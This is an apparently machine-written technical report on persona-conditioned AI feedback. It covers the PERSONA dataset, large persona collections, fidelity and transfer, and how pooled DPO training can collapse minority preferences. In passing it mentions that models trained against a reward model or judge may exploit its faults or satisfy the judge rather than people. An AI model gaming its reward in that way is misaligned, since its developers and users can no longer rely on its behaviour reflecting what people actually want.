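# Persona-Conditioned AI Feedback as a Source of Diverse Preference Data

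## Preference labels, AI judges and the reason for giving a judge a persona

Persona-conditioned AI feedback is a way to produce training data for language models. A developer gives a language model two answers to a question and a persona, which is a description of a person or group. The developer tells the model to choose between the answers as that person or a member of that group would, then uses the choice as a label to train another model. Developers already use models to compare answers in bulk. Personas are a later addition, and their proponents hope they will add variety to labels that otherwise all come from one source.

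### How preference pairs train a model

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has learned to continue text. Given a question, it may answer and then keep going with fragments of web page text. Further training on instructions and good replies produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers and stops. Many of the other qualities developers want, such as tact or the right amount of detail, are hard to define with a single correct reply. Judging which of two replies is better is far easier than writing a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well as training data.

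A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real pair as its running example. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

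The older way of using such pairs begins with a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of zero means either response is equally likely to be preferred, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since a model that drifts too far tends to exploit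 faults in the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drifting, and worked out which model would achieve it exactly. In that solution the reward of a response y equals

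r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for both responses in a pair, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The language model can therefore learn directly from the pairs. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely, with the largest changes on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

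Either way, each response gets one score, regardless of who reads it. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard formula treats all raters as if they shared the same preferences. This does little harm for a factual question, such as who the president is. But when raters are asked whether a town should tax fuel to pay for buses, two of them may disagree because they want different things, and the formula treats their disagreement as random error. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that training aims at an average preference and discards as noise the variation that a model for many kinds of people should learn from.

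### From human raters to AI judges

In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels about harm with labels from a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote a short list of principles, turned each prompt and its two responses into a multiple-choice question, and asked the model which response was better according to one of the principles. People still supplied the labels about helpfulness. The researchers named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One of their motives was speed, because developers could change the goal of training without collecting new human labels.

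A language model in this role is called a judge, and the labels it produces for training are called AI feedback. With early judges, developers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "A" or "B" as its next word. According to Lambert, it is now more common to have the judge write out its reasoning before choosing.

AI feedback spread in large part because it costs less than human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one, excluding the cost of training the annotators and setting up the judge. The gap has since widened. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert puts a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at less than one cent. His example of a small data-vendor contract lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000. AI feedback has become a default method in the research literature,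 although he adds that the leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. The difference matters because random errors largely cancel out as labels accumulate, while a biased judge repeats its error in every label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that a model trained on a judge's labels may learn to satisfy the judge rather than people. Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters, but that agreement is weak evidence on questions where the raters had no real opinion.

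### One judge, many users

Using a single AI judge makes it even harder to train a model that serves people with differing views. A pool of human raters contains some disagreement, even if the training formula then averages it away. An unconditioned judge (one without a persona) applies the same set of preferences throughout, so any leaning it has affects every label.

The obvious remedy is to ask more people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Collection took a month. Each person spent about 70 minutes on the task at £9 an hour, so the total pay was only about £16,000. But the sample was confined to English speakers and still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli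 and colleagues (2025) collected a larger dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who were paid between $28 and $90 an hour.

Lambert explains that preference labels work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it. A panel's labels therefore lose some of their value as soon as the developer moves on to a new model, and nobody can call the same 1,500 people back every few weeks. This may be a bigger problem than the cost of the panel. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with testing and propose synthetic personas as stand-in raters that any researcher can consult again under the same conditions.

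### Asking a judge to rate as someone else

The technique is simple. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the prompt describes the persona and the task, then gives the text to rate. Some of the paper's personas have a single attribute ("Muslim", "15-year-old"), and others combine several ("a 25-year-old Caucasian male"). Other researchers write whole biographies.

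Giving a judge a different persona can change which response it prefers. Suppose a user asks, "Should our town raise its fuel tax to pay for more buses?" Response A recommends the tax because buses relieve traffic and help people who cannot drive. Response B advises against it because the tax falls hardest on people who drive long distances and live where buses won't run. The developer sends this pair to the judge twice, using prompts that differ only in the opening persona. In the first, the judge is a 61-year-old farmer in a rural county who votes conservative. In the second, it is a 26-year-old who rents a flat in a large city and votes for the left. The judge picks B as the farmer and A as the renter, so the dataset now holds two opposite labels for the same pair of responses.

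No farmer or renter took part, although the labels look like a disagreement between two voters. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating a plausible synthetic persona as equivalent to a respondent drawn from a population. Using many different personas also does not show how common each opinion is.

### Three meanings of pluralism

"Serving many views" can mean several things. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three, and the fuel tax will do as an example for each.

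A model has Overton pluralism if its answer covers all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked about the fuel tax, such a model would give the arguments for and against it, and perhaps a compromise in which rural drivers get a rebate. This approach suits advice on contested matters, but it is hard to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many would present fringe opinions as equal to well-supported ones.

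Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a requested view. A user might ask how the tax looks to someone who cares most about rural living costs, and the model would argue against the tax on those grounds. The requested view may belong to a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. Sorensen and colleagues caution that broad categories invite stereotypes and flattening, which means showing less variety within a group than there really is.

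Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of the town's residents favour the tax and 40% oppose it, the model recommends it in about 60 of every 100 conversations and advises against it in the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey but less suited to giving advice, because each user sees only one opinion. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to decide which population it should copy.

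A single model may be unable to meet all of these standards at once. For example, an answer that always lists every view does not match a population in which most people hold only one. If the developer keeps each preference label together with the persona that produced it, the trained model can learn to answer differently on request, which is steerable pluralism. In pooled training, the developer mixes labels from many personas without telling the model which persona gave which, hoping to achieve one of the other two kinds of pluralism. Overton pluralism looks the harder of the two, since the labels would have to favour responses that present several views, and a judge playing a committed partisan may well pick the one-sided response.

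### Fidelity and transfer

The case for persona-conditioned feedback depends on two claims. The first, fidelity, is that the labels match those that real members of the named group would give. The second, transfer, is that training on the labels widens the range of views the resulting model serves.

Fidelity needs a precise measure because the members of a group rarely all agree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares a judge with a group's label distribution, the shares of its members who give each possible rating to the same item, and tests whether naming the group moves the judge towards that distribution or away from it. Suppose that 70% of conservative farmers would choose response B and 30% response A. Over repeated runs, an unconditioned judge splits evenly between the two, while a judge given the farmer persona picks B every time. A standard measure of distance is half the sum of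 the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. By that measure, the unconditioned judge is 0.2 away from the farmers and the persona-conditioned judge is 0.3 away, so the persona made the match worse. But it also raised the chance of correctly guessing a single farmer's choice from 50% to 70%. Whether a persona appears to work can therefore depend on which of these measures a researcher reports.

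A strong reaction to the persona is therefore weak evidence that a judge is faithful. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, where a faithful judge's labels should barely change with the persona. A judge whose labels still differ widely between groups on such questions is producing caricature, which means it exaggerates a group's distinctive traits whatever the question.

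Even if every preference label is accurate, the trained model may not reproduce the mix of views in the labels. Suppose 60% of the labels favour A and 40% favour B, and the model can give only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. The best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived, the trained model answers A 60% of the time when the penalty β is 1, which matches the labels. When β is 0.1, it answers A about 98% of the time and gives the minority's preferred answer only about 2% of the time.

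Transfer can also fail before any labelling begins. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, a religious rater has to choose between two replies they don't want, and the model won't learn to write a religious one even if the label accurately reflects the rater's preference.

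Transfer can also occur without fidelity. If pooled training on persona labels widens a model's range, it will still do so after the farmer's and the renter's names are swapped on every label. The swapped labels misdescribe both groups, but the pooled dataset never contained the names, so it is unchanged and training produces the same model. In a similar example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses the two. Its overall share is correct at 0.5, but its estimate for each group is off by 0.6.

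A developer who only wants a model that gives a wider range of responses might accept such labels, but one who tells farmers that their views went into the training could not. Testing the claim of fidelity requires ratings from real members of the group. Testing the claim of transfer requires comparing a model trained on the persona labels with one trained on ordinary labels.

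## How persona-conditioned preference data are made

Developers can introduce a persona at different points in making preference data. In the fuel-tax example, the judge read two finished responses and chose between them as the farmer or the renter. For the PERSONA dataset (2024), Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 write an answer and then rewrite it to suit a persona, and they recorded the rewritten version as the one the persona prefers. Other developers use personas only to generate the questions, and have a judge with no persona choose between the responses.

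### Building the PERSONA profiles

Castricato and colleagues started from the Public Use Microdata Sample, which contains individual responses to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They used individual responses because ordinary census tables give totals for traits such as age and education but show much less about how those traits combine in one person. They drew attributes such as age, ancestry, occupation and income from the sample and asked GPT-4 whether each resulting profile was consistent. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles, and the team replaced them. The filter is meant to catch cases such as a child who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars, though it may also remove some profiles that match real but unusual people.

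Next, the researchers drew scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a published questionnaire, and picked core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-compiled list. GPT-4 then filled in open-ended fields such as lifestyle. A complete profile has 33 attributes, some of which may be blank.

One sample profile describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager with an income of $178,900. She is a liberal and a Democrat, gardens, gestures while she talks and scores extremely high on openness. Another describes a ten-year-old girl born in California who likes to express herself by drawing and whose political views are listed as "Too young to have political views".

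The American Community Survey has no questions about religion or party, so in PERSONA those attributes come from the later steps rather than from a real respondent. They probably matter most when someone judges an answer to a contested question. Such gaps are a general problem. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) explains that data about real people are scattered across separate datasets, so nobody can combine them into complete and realistic profiles. A language model usually fills the gaps.

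The finished set has 1,586 personas. Taken one attribute at a time, they closely resemble the US population.

### Turning a profile into preference pairs

The questions come from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM conversations. Castricato and colleagues dropped prompts that had no question mark or fewer than five words, then used GPT-4 to remove those unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 prompts. The filtering keeps questions on which personas could plausibly differ, but it removes those on which groups hardly differ, where caricature would be exposed.

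The researchers paired personas with prompts at random because, in PRISM, people's backgrounds correlate with the topics they raise. If mostly religious people asked about abortion, for instance, a model trained on the original pairings might learn to give a religious answer to anyone who brought it up.

Each preference pair then takes four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the question without seeing the persona. The researchers treat this as an answer for a "representative" user.
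2. GPT-4 reads the persona and the answer, and writes a critique of what would and would not appeal to that person.
3. GPT-4 revises the answer in line with the critique. Its instructions are to be subtle and not to mention the persona's attributes.
4. The researchers label the revised answer as preferred and the original as rejected.

They chose rewriting over the usual method of having a rater compare several answers from the same model. Strong models have already been through preference training, so their answers may all reflect similar views. Rewriting avoids this problem because GPT-4 can write a religious reply when both candidate answers are secular.

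The drawback is that nobody chooses between the two responses. GPT-4 writes the original first and the rewrite second, and the rewrite is always labelled as the preferred response. In the fuel tax example, the farmer's pair would be a general answer and a version rewritten for the farmer, and the renter's pair would be the same general answer and a version rewritten for the renter. Because neither persona sees the other's version, PERSONA never gives opposite labels to the same two responses, as the farmer and the renter did when they labelled responses directly.

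For each persona, the researchers made 150 pairs from a training set of 3,000 prompts and another 50 from the remaining 868. That gives 200 pairs per persona and 317,200 in total, split evenly between training and testing. The public release by Castricato and colleagues is smaller, with about 1,000 personas and 200,000 pairs.

The prompts also push GPT-4 toward short responses. Whatever the persona, the critique prompt includes the claim that the demographic "prefers short answers" and will hate a long suggestion. The revision prompt requires fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the original. This prevents rewrites from being preferred simply because they are longer, but if GPT-4 followed the instruction, the preferred response is nearly always the shorter one. A reward model could then predict most of the labels by counting words and learn nothing about the personas.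 Anyone who trains a model on PERSONA should compare it with one trained only to prefer brevity.

Castricato and colleagues tested their assumption that a persona prefers its own rewrite. They gave the original response and the rewrite to an evaluator playing the persona, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. If that rate holds across all 317,200 labels, the evaluator would reverse about 12,700 of them.

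But the evaluator was also GPT-4 and was given the same profile as the model that wrote the revision, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4 interprets the profile consistently. It does not show that the rewrite suits this persona better than one written for another persona would. One could test this by giving the evaluator the farmer's profile and having it choose between the farmer's rewrite and the renter's. If it chose each about half the time, the rewrites would be better or shorter in general, and the profile would have added nothing.

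### The human check

Castricato and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research subjects, and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each persona had ten questions, with answers that GPT-4 had revised using the same kind of critique.

The researchers told participants to set aside their own preferences, put themselves in the mindset of the person described, choose the answer that person would prefer and explain why. They paid a larger bonus for better explanations. They then compared the majority answer from three of the four participants with the choices that GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mistral Large made when playing the same persona.

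They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappas for GPT-4 and the participants were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. If GPT-4 and a participant each choose between two options equally often, they would agree on 50% of questions by chance, and kappas of 0.6 and 0.8 mean they agree on 80% and 90%.

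Each persona has only ten questions, so a single changed answer moves raw agreement by 10 percentage points and kappa by about 0.2, which is the width of the whole range. The paper is also inconsistent about which model agreed most with people. It first singles out GPT-4 for its high agreement, then reports higher agreement for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

The main limitation, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the participants were imitating the personas, just as the models were. The researchers did not recruit them from the groups described. The check therefore shows that people and models draw similar conclusions from the same description, which matters because a model that misread the profiles would be useless as a stand-in rater. But it can't show what a retired Filipino-American manager would actually choose. If the participants and GPT-4 share a stereotype about such women,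 the stereotype raises their agreement.

SynthLabs, the company behind the dataset, draws a stronger conclusion than the paper does in *Synthetic-Personas*, the description published with the released profiles. It claims that the paper showed a strong correlation with "real human preferences", and suggests using the data as a substitute for human views on controversial matters. The experiment did not measure anyone's own preferences. Castricato and colleagues list among the paper's limitations the risk that the feedback differs from real preferences, the restriction to the United States, and the possibility that models play marginalised groups less well.

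### The benchmark

The researchers turned the personas into a test called PERSONA Bench. A model answers a question for a given persona, and a judge decides whether the answer needs revision to suit that persona. Models without access to the persona passed only about 5% of the time, regardless of their size. Models did best when they summarised the relevant parts of the profile before answering. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. When models had up to 16 attempts at each question, Llama 3 70B overtook all the OpenAI models tested.

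These scores measure whether a model can write what the judge expects the persona to like. A model could score well by exaggerating each group's traits if the judge exaggerated them too.

### Having personas score existing responses

In direct labelling, the persona-conditioned judge evaluates responses that were written without its persona in mind. This is closer to what human raters do, and the preferred response is not determined in advance.

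In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, play 14 personas, including a professor, a chief executive, a parent, a child, a lawyer and a non-native speaker. They prompted the model to score from 0 to 10 how much the persona liked an answer, based on the persona's own taste, and to give a short explanation. The answers came from 2,000 entries in UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of prompts and model responses.

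Scores like these are easy to convert into preference pairs. If the lawyer gives one answer an 8 and another a 5, the first is preferred. The researchers instead wanted to predict the personas' scores from those of ten ordinary judges. Each judge scored the answer on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, and a small statistical model learned to combine their scores.

They reported the results as R², the share of the variation in the personas' scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With one randomly chosen persona's score as the target for each answer, the best learned model reached 0.578, compared with 0.498 for a plain average of the ten grades and 0.353 for the best single judge. When the researchers averaged all 14 personas' scores for each answer before training, R² rose to about 0.69.

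That rise reflects an easier target, not better modelling of diverse preferences. The predictor sees the ten grades but not which persona gave the score. If the professor gives an answer 9 and the child gives it 3, the best single prediction is 6, which suits neither. Averaging the scores first makes the target easier to predict because it removes the disagreement the personas were meant to supply. Predictors trained for one persona at a time show how much the personas differed, with an R² of 0.693 for the student and 0.442 for the child.

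The harmlessness grade contributed almost nothing to predicting what the personas liked, which Sprejer and colleagues consider worrying for applications where safety matters. They also deliberately corrupted some of the personas' scores. The predictor still performed fairly well when the errors were random, but did much worse when the corrupted personas avoided the ends of the scale or consistently scored too high or too low.

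The study involved no human raters, and Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge the circularity of using one set of model judgments to predict another. Their personas also differ in kind from the PERSONA profiles. The description of the chief executive includes a preference for concise, practical answers, so the judge only has to apply it. Fidelity is much harder to achieve with a census profile, because the judge has to infer what a person would like from details such as age, job and birthplace.

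Numerical scores also need checking, because they can contradict the persona's own verdict. In *A Persona-Based Evaluation Framework for Pluralistic Alignment in Generative AI*, Karagöz (2026) had GPT-4o rate texts as each of 40 hand-written personas. Each rating included a score and a verdict from a fixed list that was meant to match it. One persona gave a text 4.8 out of 5 for relevance but chose the verdict that it strayed from the topic in several places. This is one example from a small study, but a developer who kept only the score would have missed the contradiction.

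Asking the judge to choose between responses avoids the scale. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), the judge receives a persona and two responses and must output "First" or "Second". Its task is to predict which response a particular human is more likely to prefer, whereas Sprejer and colleagues ask the model what it likes while in character.

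### Large persona collections

Collections of more than a few thousand personas are available to download. The best-known are much larger than PERSONA, but developers mostly use them for something other than preference data.

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes Persona Hub, a collection of personas that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent extracted from web pages. They showed a language model a piece of text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A page about injections for children, for example, yielded a paediatric nurse. Because some people leave little trace on the web, the researchers then asked who might be close to each persona, which added the nurse's young patient. They repeated this step six times. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas, most of them one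 or two sentences long.

That number equals about 13% of the world's population, but the collection is not a sample of that population, because how often a type of person appears depends on what people publish online and what the model infers from it. The descriptions also centre on occupations and interests, which suits their purpose of making a model's output more varied. A model asked for a difficult mathematics problem tends to produce variations on a few themes, but it produces a different problem for each persona when asked for one that suits, for example, a chemical kinetics researcher or a removal driver.

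*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, used personas to generate prompts but not to judge responses. It used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub to generate mathematics problems, programming tasks and instructions with checkable requirements, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs. At the preference stage, GPT-4o compared responses on four general qualities, without any persona. Of the roughly 425,000 prompts set aside for that stage, 19,890 came from the persona-based instructions and none from the persona-based mathematics or programming sets.

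The chip company NVIDIA bases its Nemotron-Personas collection on official statistics instead. *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, by Meyer and Corneil, describes a four-stage process. First, NVIDIA draws Big Five personality scores and converts them into phrases such as "generally reserved". Second, it samples age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place from a statistical model of how these traits occur together in the census. Third, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, the language model turns all of this into nine short portraits, covering matters such as work, money, health, travel and food. None is about politics or religion, so a judge using one of these personas to assess the fuel tax would have to guess the person's views from their job and where they live.

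The statistical model matters because language models are poor at reproducing demographic distributions. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that a language model alone failed to reproduce even the US age distribution. By August 2026, the collection had ten regional datasets covering areas with about 2.4 billion inhabitants.

The advertised totals overstate the number of distinct people. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that the Korean dataset has one million records, each with seven descriptions of the same imaginary person, such as a sports portrait and a food portrait, and that NVIDIA counts these as 7 million personas. A dataset can also get each trait right separately but get the combinations wrong, which is the subject of *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026),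 an audit of the same dataset. Many occupations in Korea are strongly divided by sex, and men are subject to conscription. A dataset could have the correct share of women and the correct share of each occupation, and still have the wrong share of women within occupations.

Greco and colleagues list many uses of the collection. NVIDIA trained its own models on conversations in which a persona plays a user who needs help with a task, and on long documents made by joining persona records. The research institute Ai2 used the American personas to generate about 220,000 instruction records for each training mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. A Japanese company used elderly personas to test whether a model resisted harmful requests. None of the listed uses has a persona choose between two responses, so the popularity of these collections is not evidence that persona-conditioned preference labels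 work.

Some persona collections are built mainly for simulation. *MatrAIx* (2026) contains 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, and uses personas to answer surveys and try out websites and apps. In a controlled study, the personas showed or correctly withheld an assigned behaviour in 91.5% of 400 trials. This figure measures how well a model follows its instructions, not whether real people of the kind described behave that way.

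### Choices that affect the labels

The source of a profile limits which claims a developer can test. Census records let a developer weight each group properly, but contain no opinions. Social media provides plenty of opinions, but from an unrepresentative set of people. *Synthia* (2025), for instance, builds its personas from English-language posts on Bluesky. The PLURAL pipeline starts from survey answers, which supply both a respondent's background and some of their views.

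More detail may make personas more realistic, but it also makes their labels harder to check. *DeepPersona* (2025) argues that most synthetic personas are too shallow, and reports that its richer profiles came 17% closer to real national results on a Big Five test than citizens simulated by a language model without them. Preferences between responses may behave differently from personality scores. Researchers can check a "conservative farmer" persona by comparing its ratings with those of real conservative farmers. But a profile of a 73-year-old with 33 specified attributes describes no real person, so researchers can only compare averages over many such profiles with real data.

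It is also unclear how much each persona attribute affects the preferences. Castricato and colleagues took personas with three attributes, added a fourth and measured how much the preferences changed, repeating this 40 times for each attribute. No single attribute dominated. The test used much shorter profiles than the dataset does, so it doesn't show whether a thirtieth attribute makes any difference.

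A persona can choose only among the candidate responses it is given, so its preferences depend on who writes them. Existing responses may all miss what a group wants, while rewritten ones reflect the model's assumptions about what the group wants. A developer can also infer personas from an existing pair of responses. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), a model reads the preferred and the rejected response and infers what kind of user would favour each one. Rejected responses often suited people who like brevity and directness. Three doctoral students reviewed 80 of the inferred personas and found those for preferred and rejected responses plausible, which suggests that some rejected responses suit other users. But a persona invented to explain a choice is not independent evidence that such people would make it.

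Finally, the developer must decide whether to keep the persona with the label. PERSONA stores the profile alongside each pair, whereas Sprejer and colleagues' predictor never receives it. Distributional preference reward modelling is a compromise that keeps the spread of ratings for each response instead of a single judgement. Keeping the persona is the safer default, since a developer can always pool the data across personas later but cannot recover discarded personas.

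## What theory says about persona labels and about pooling them

The earlier example with a 60/40 split showed that accurate labels can still produce a model that nearly always gives the same answer. This happens because of how training turns labels into scores, and scores into probabilities.

### How pooling can erase disagreement

Statisticians call the formula introduced earlier, in which a rater prefers X to Y with probability σ(r(X) − r(Y)), the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose many personas label the same pair, and 70% of the labels favour X. Training looks for the score gap d that makes those labels most probable, which means maximising

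0.7 log σ(d) + 0.3 log(1 − σ(d))

The maximum is where σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. No information is lost at this stage, because anyone who knows the gap d can calculate the 70/30 split from it.

The loss comes when the developer trains a language model on the scores. Under Rafailov and colleagues' formula, each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give X or Y, the trained model favours X by (7/3)^(1/β) to 1. It therefore gives X 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1, where the odds are about 4,800 to 1.

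Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range even a slim majority can take over, as this calculation from an even start shows:

| Labels favouring X | Answers giving X, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
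| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The starting model's initial tendency does little to prevent this. If it gives X only 10% of the time, training on the 70/30 labels at β = 0.1 still raises that to 99.8%. Adding more personas doesn't help either unless they change the overall 70/30 split.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which a model trained for a limited number of steps may not reach. However, Slocum and colleagues cite several studies that measured a loss of variety after RLHF and DPO. The argument also depends on personas disagreeing about the same two responses. They never do in the PERSONA dataset, so training on its pooled data would favour all the rewrites and any traits they share, such as being short.

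*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects remove the disagreement even earlier, by reducing several raters' labels to a majority vote before training. The 70/30 split then enters the dataset as 100/0, and no choice of β can recover it.

If the raw labels survive, a different penalty can preserve the split. The standard penalty does two jobs: it keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. With α as the weight on variety and p as the share of raters who prefer y, the solution for two responses is

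π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

When the starting split is even, α = 1 reproduces the 70/30 split for any β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the problem "preference collapse" and proposes a similar remedy, a fixed-weight reward for variety.

In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between the standard one and α = 1, because answer quality fell as variety rose. Some sharpening is useful when disagreement is just error. In one dataset used in the study, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably noise. A developer would therefore want to know whether two personas disagree because of different values or because the judge is inconsistent.

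Dropping the scores doesn't solve the problem. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also survey, the developer trains a model to produce responses that raters prefer to those of any rival model. If one response wins a majority against every other, and there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best model always gives that response. The method mixes responses when majorities form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

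### How a judge can be right overall and wrong about each group

The labels so far have been accurate, but a judge might instead give every member of a group the same answer. Suppose farmers and renters are groups of equal size, and 60% of farmers and 40% of renters prefer X to Y. Half of all people then choose X, so if X counts as 1 and Y as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total. The other 96% is disagreement within each group.

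A judge that returns each group's most likely answer picks X for every farmer and Y for every renter. The population total for X is still 50% because, as Wu and Bodhwani explain, it is the sum of the groups' shares weighted by their size (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0). But the variance between groups is now 0.5² = 0.25, which is 100% of the total variance. The judge has removed all disagreement within each group, and a check against the population total wouldn't reveal it.

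A test of individual predictions would again favour the less faithful judge, which is correct for 60% of people. A judge that picked X for a random 60% of farmers and a random 40% of renters would be correct for only 52%.

When the groups differ in size, flattening also distorts the total across groups. If farmers make up 70% of the population, accurate labels favour X 54% of the time and flattened labels favour it 70% of the time. Pooled training at β = 0.1 raises these shares to 83% and 99.98%, so flattening makes the effect of pooling worse.

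Real models show a milder form of the same pattern. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each one's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's. The persona's attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in people's answers but, on the same scale, 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Asking the models again restored little of the missing variety, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the attributes left unexplained.

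The gap can be wider on individual questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. The paper presents this as the opposite of flattening because it uses the word to mean blurring the differences between groups. This report uses it to mean less variety within a group, and in that sense the result is evidence of flattening. Both papers study survey answers, and the results could differ for choices between two responses.

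The cause is less clear. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that pretraining discourages a wide range of answers because it rewards a model for predicting likely text. This is only part of an explanation, because a model does best at that task by giving each answer its true frequency, and sampling from such a model would produce X for 60% of farmers. Something else must make it favour the most common answer. For example, developers may always take the judge's most probable answer, or the judge's preference training may have sharpened its answers, as in the table above.

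### What a persona prompt can and cannot add

A persona prompt gives the judge a description of people, with no new evidence of what they prefer. Information theory makes this precise with the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot create new information about its source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use it to explain when synthetic data improve a model. To apply it here, let G be a group's real preferences, M what the judge has learned, T the profile text and L the labels. The labels depend only on M, T and random sampling, so

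I(G; L) ≤ I(G; M, T)

where I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. A million labels can't carry more information about farmers than the judge and the profile already contained.

Suppose 60% of farmers prefer X, but the judge, given a farmer persona, picks X 90% of the time. Running it 10,000 times would measure the 90% very precisely but would not reduce the error of 30 percentage points. A random sample of three farmers would have a typical error of about 28 points. If the judge were off by only 5 points, it would take about 96 farmers to match it. Whether the judge is worth using therefore depends on the size of its bias, and a developer needs some real ratings to estimate that.

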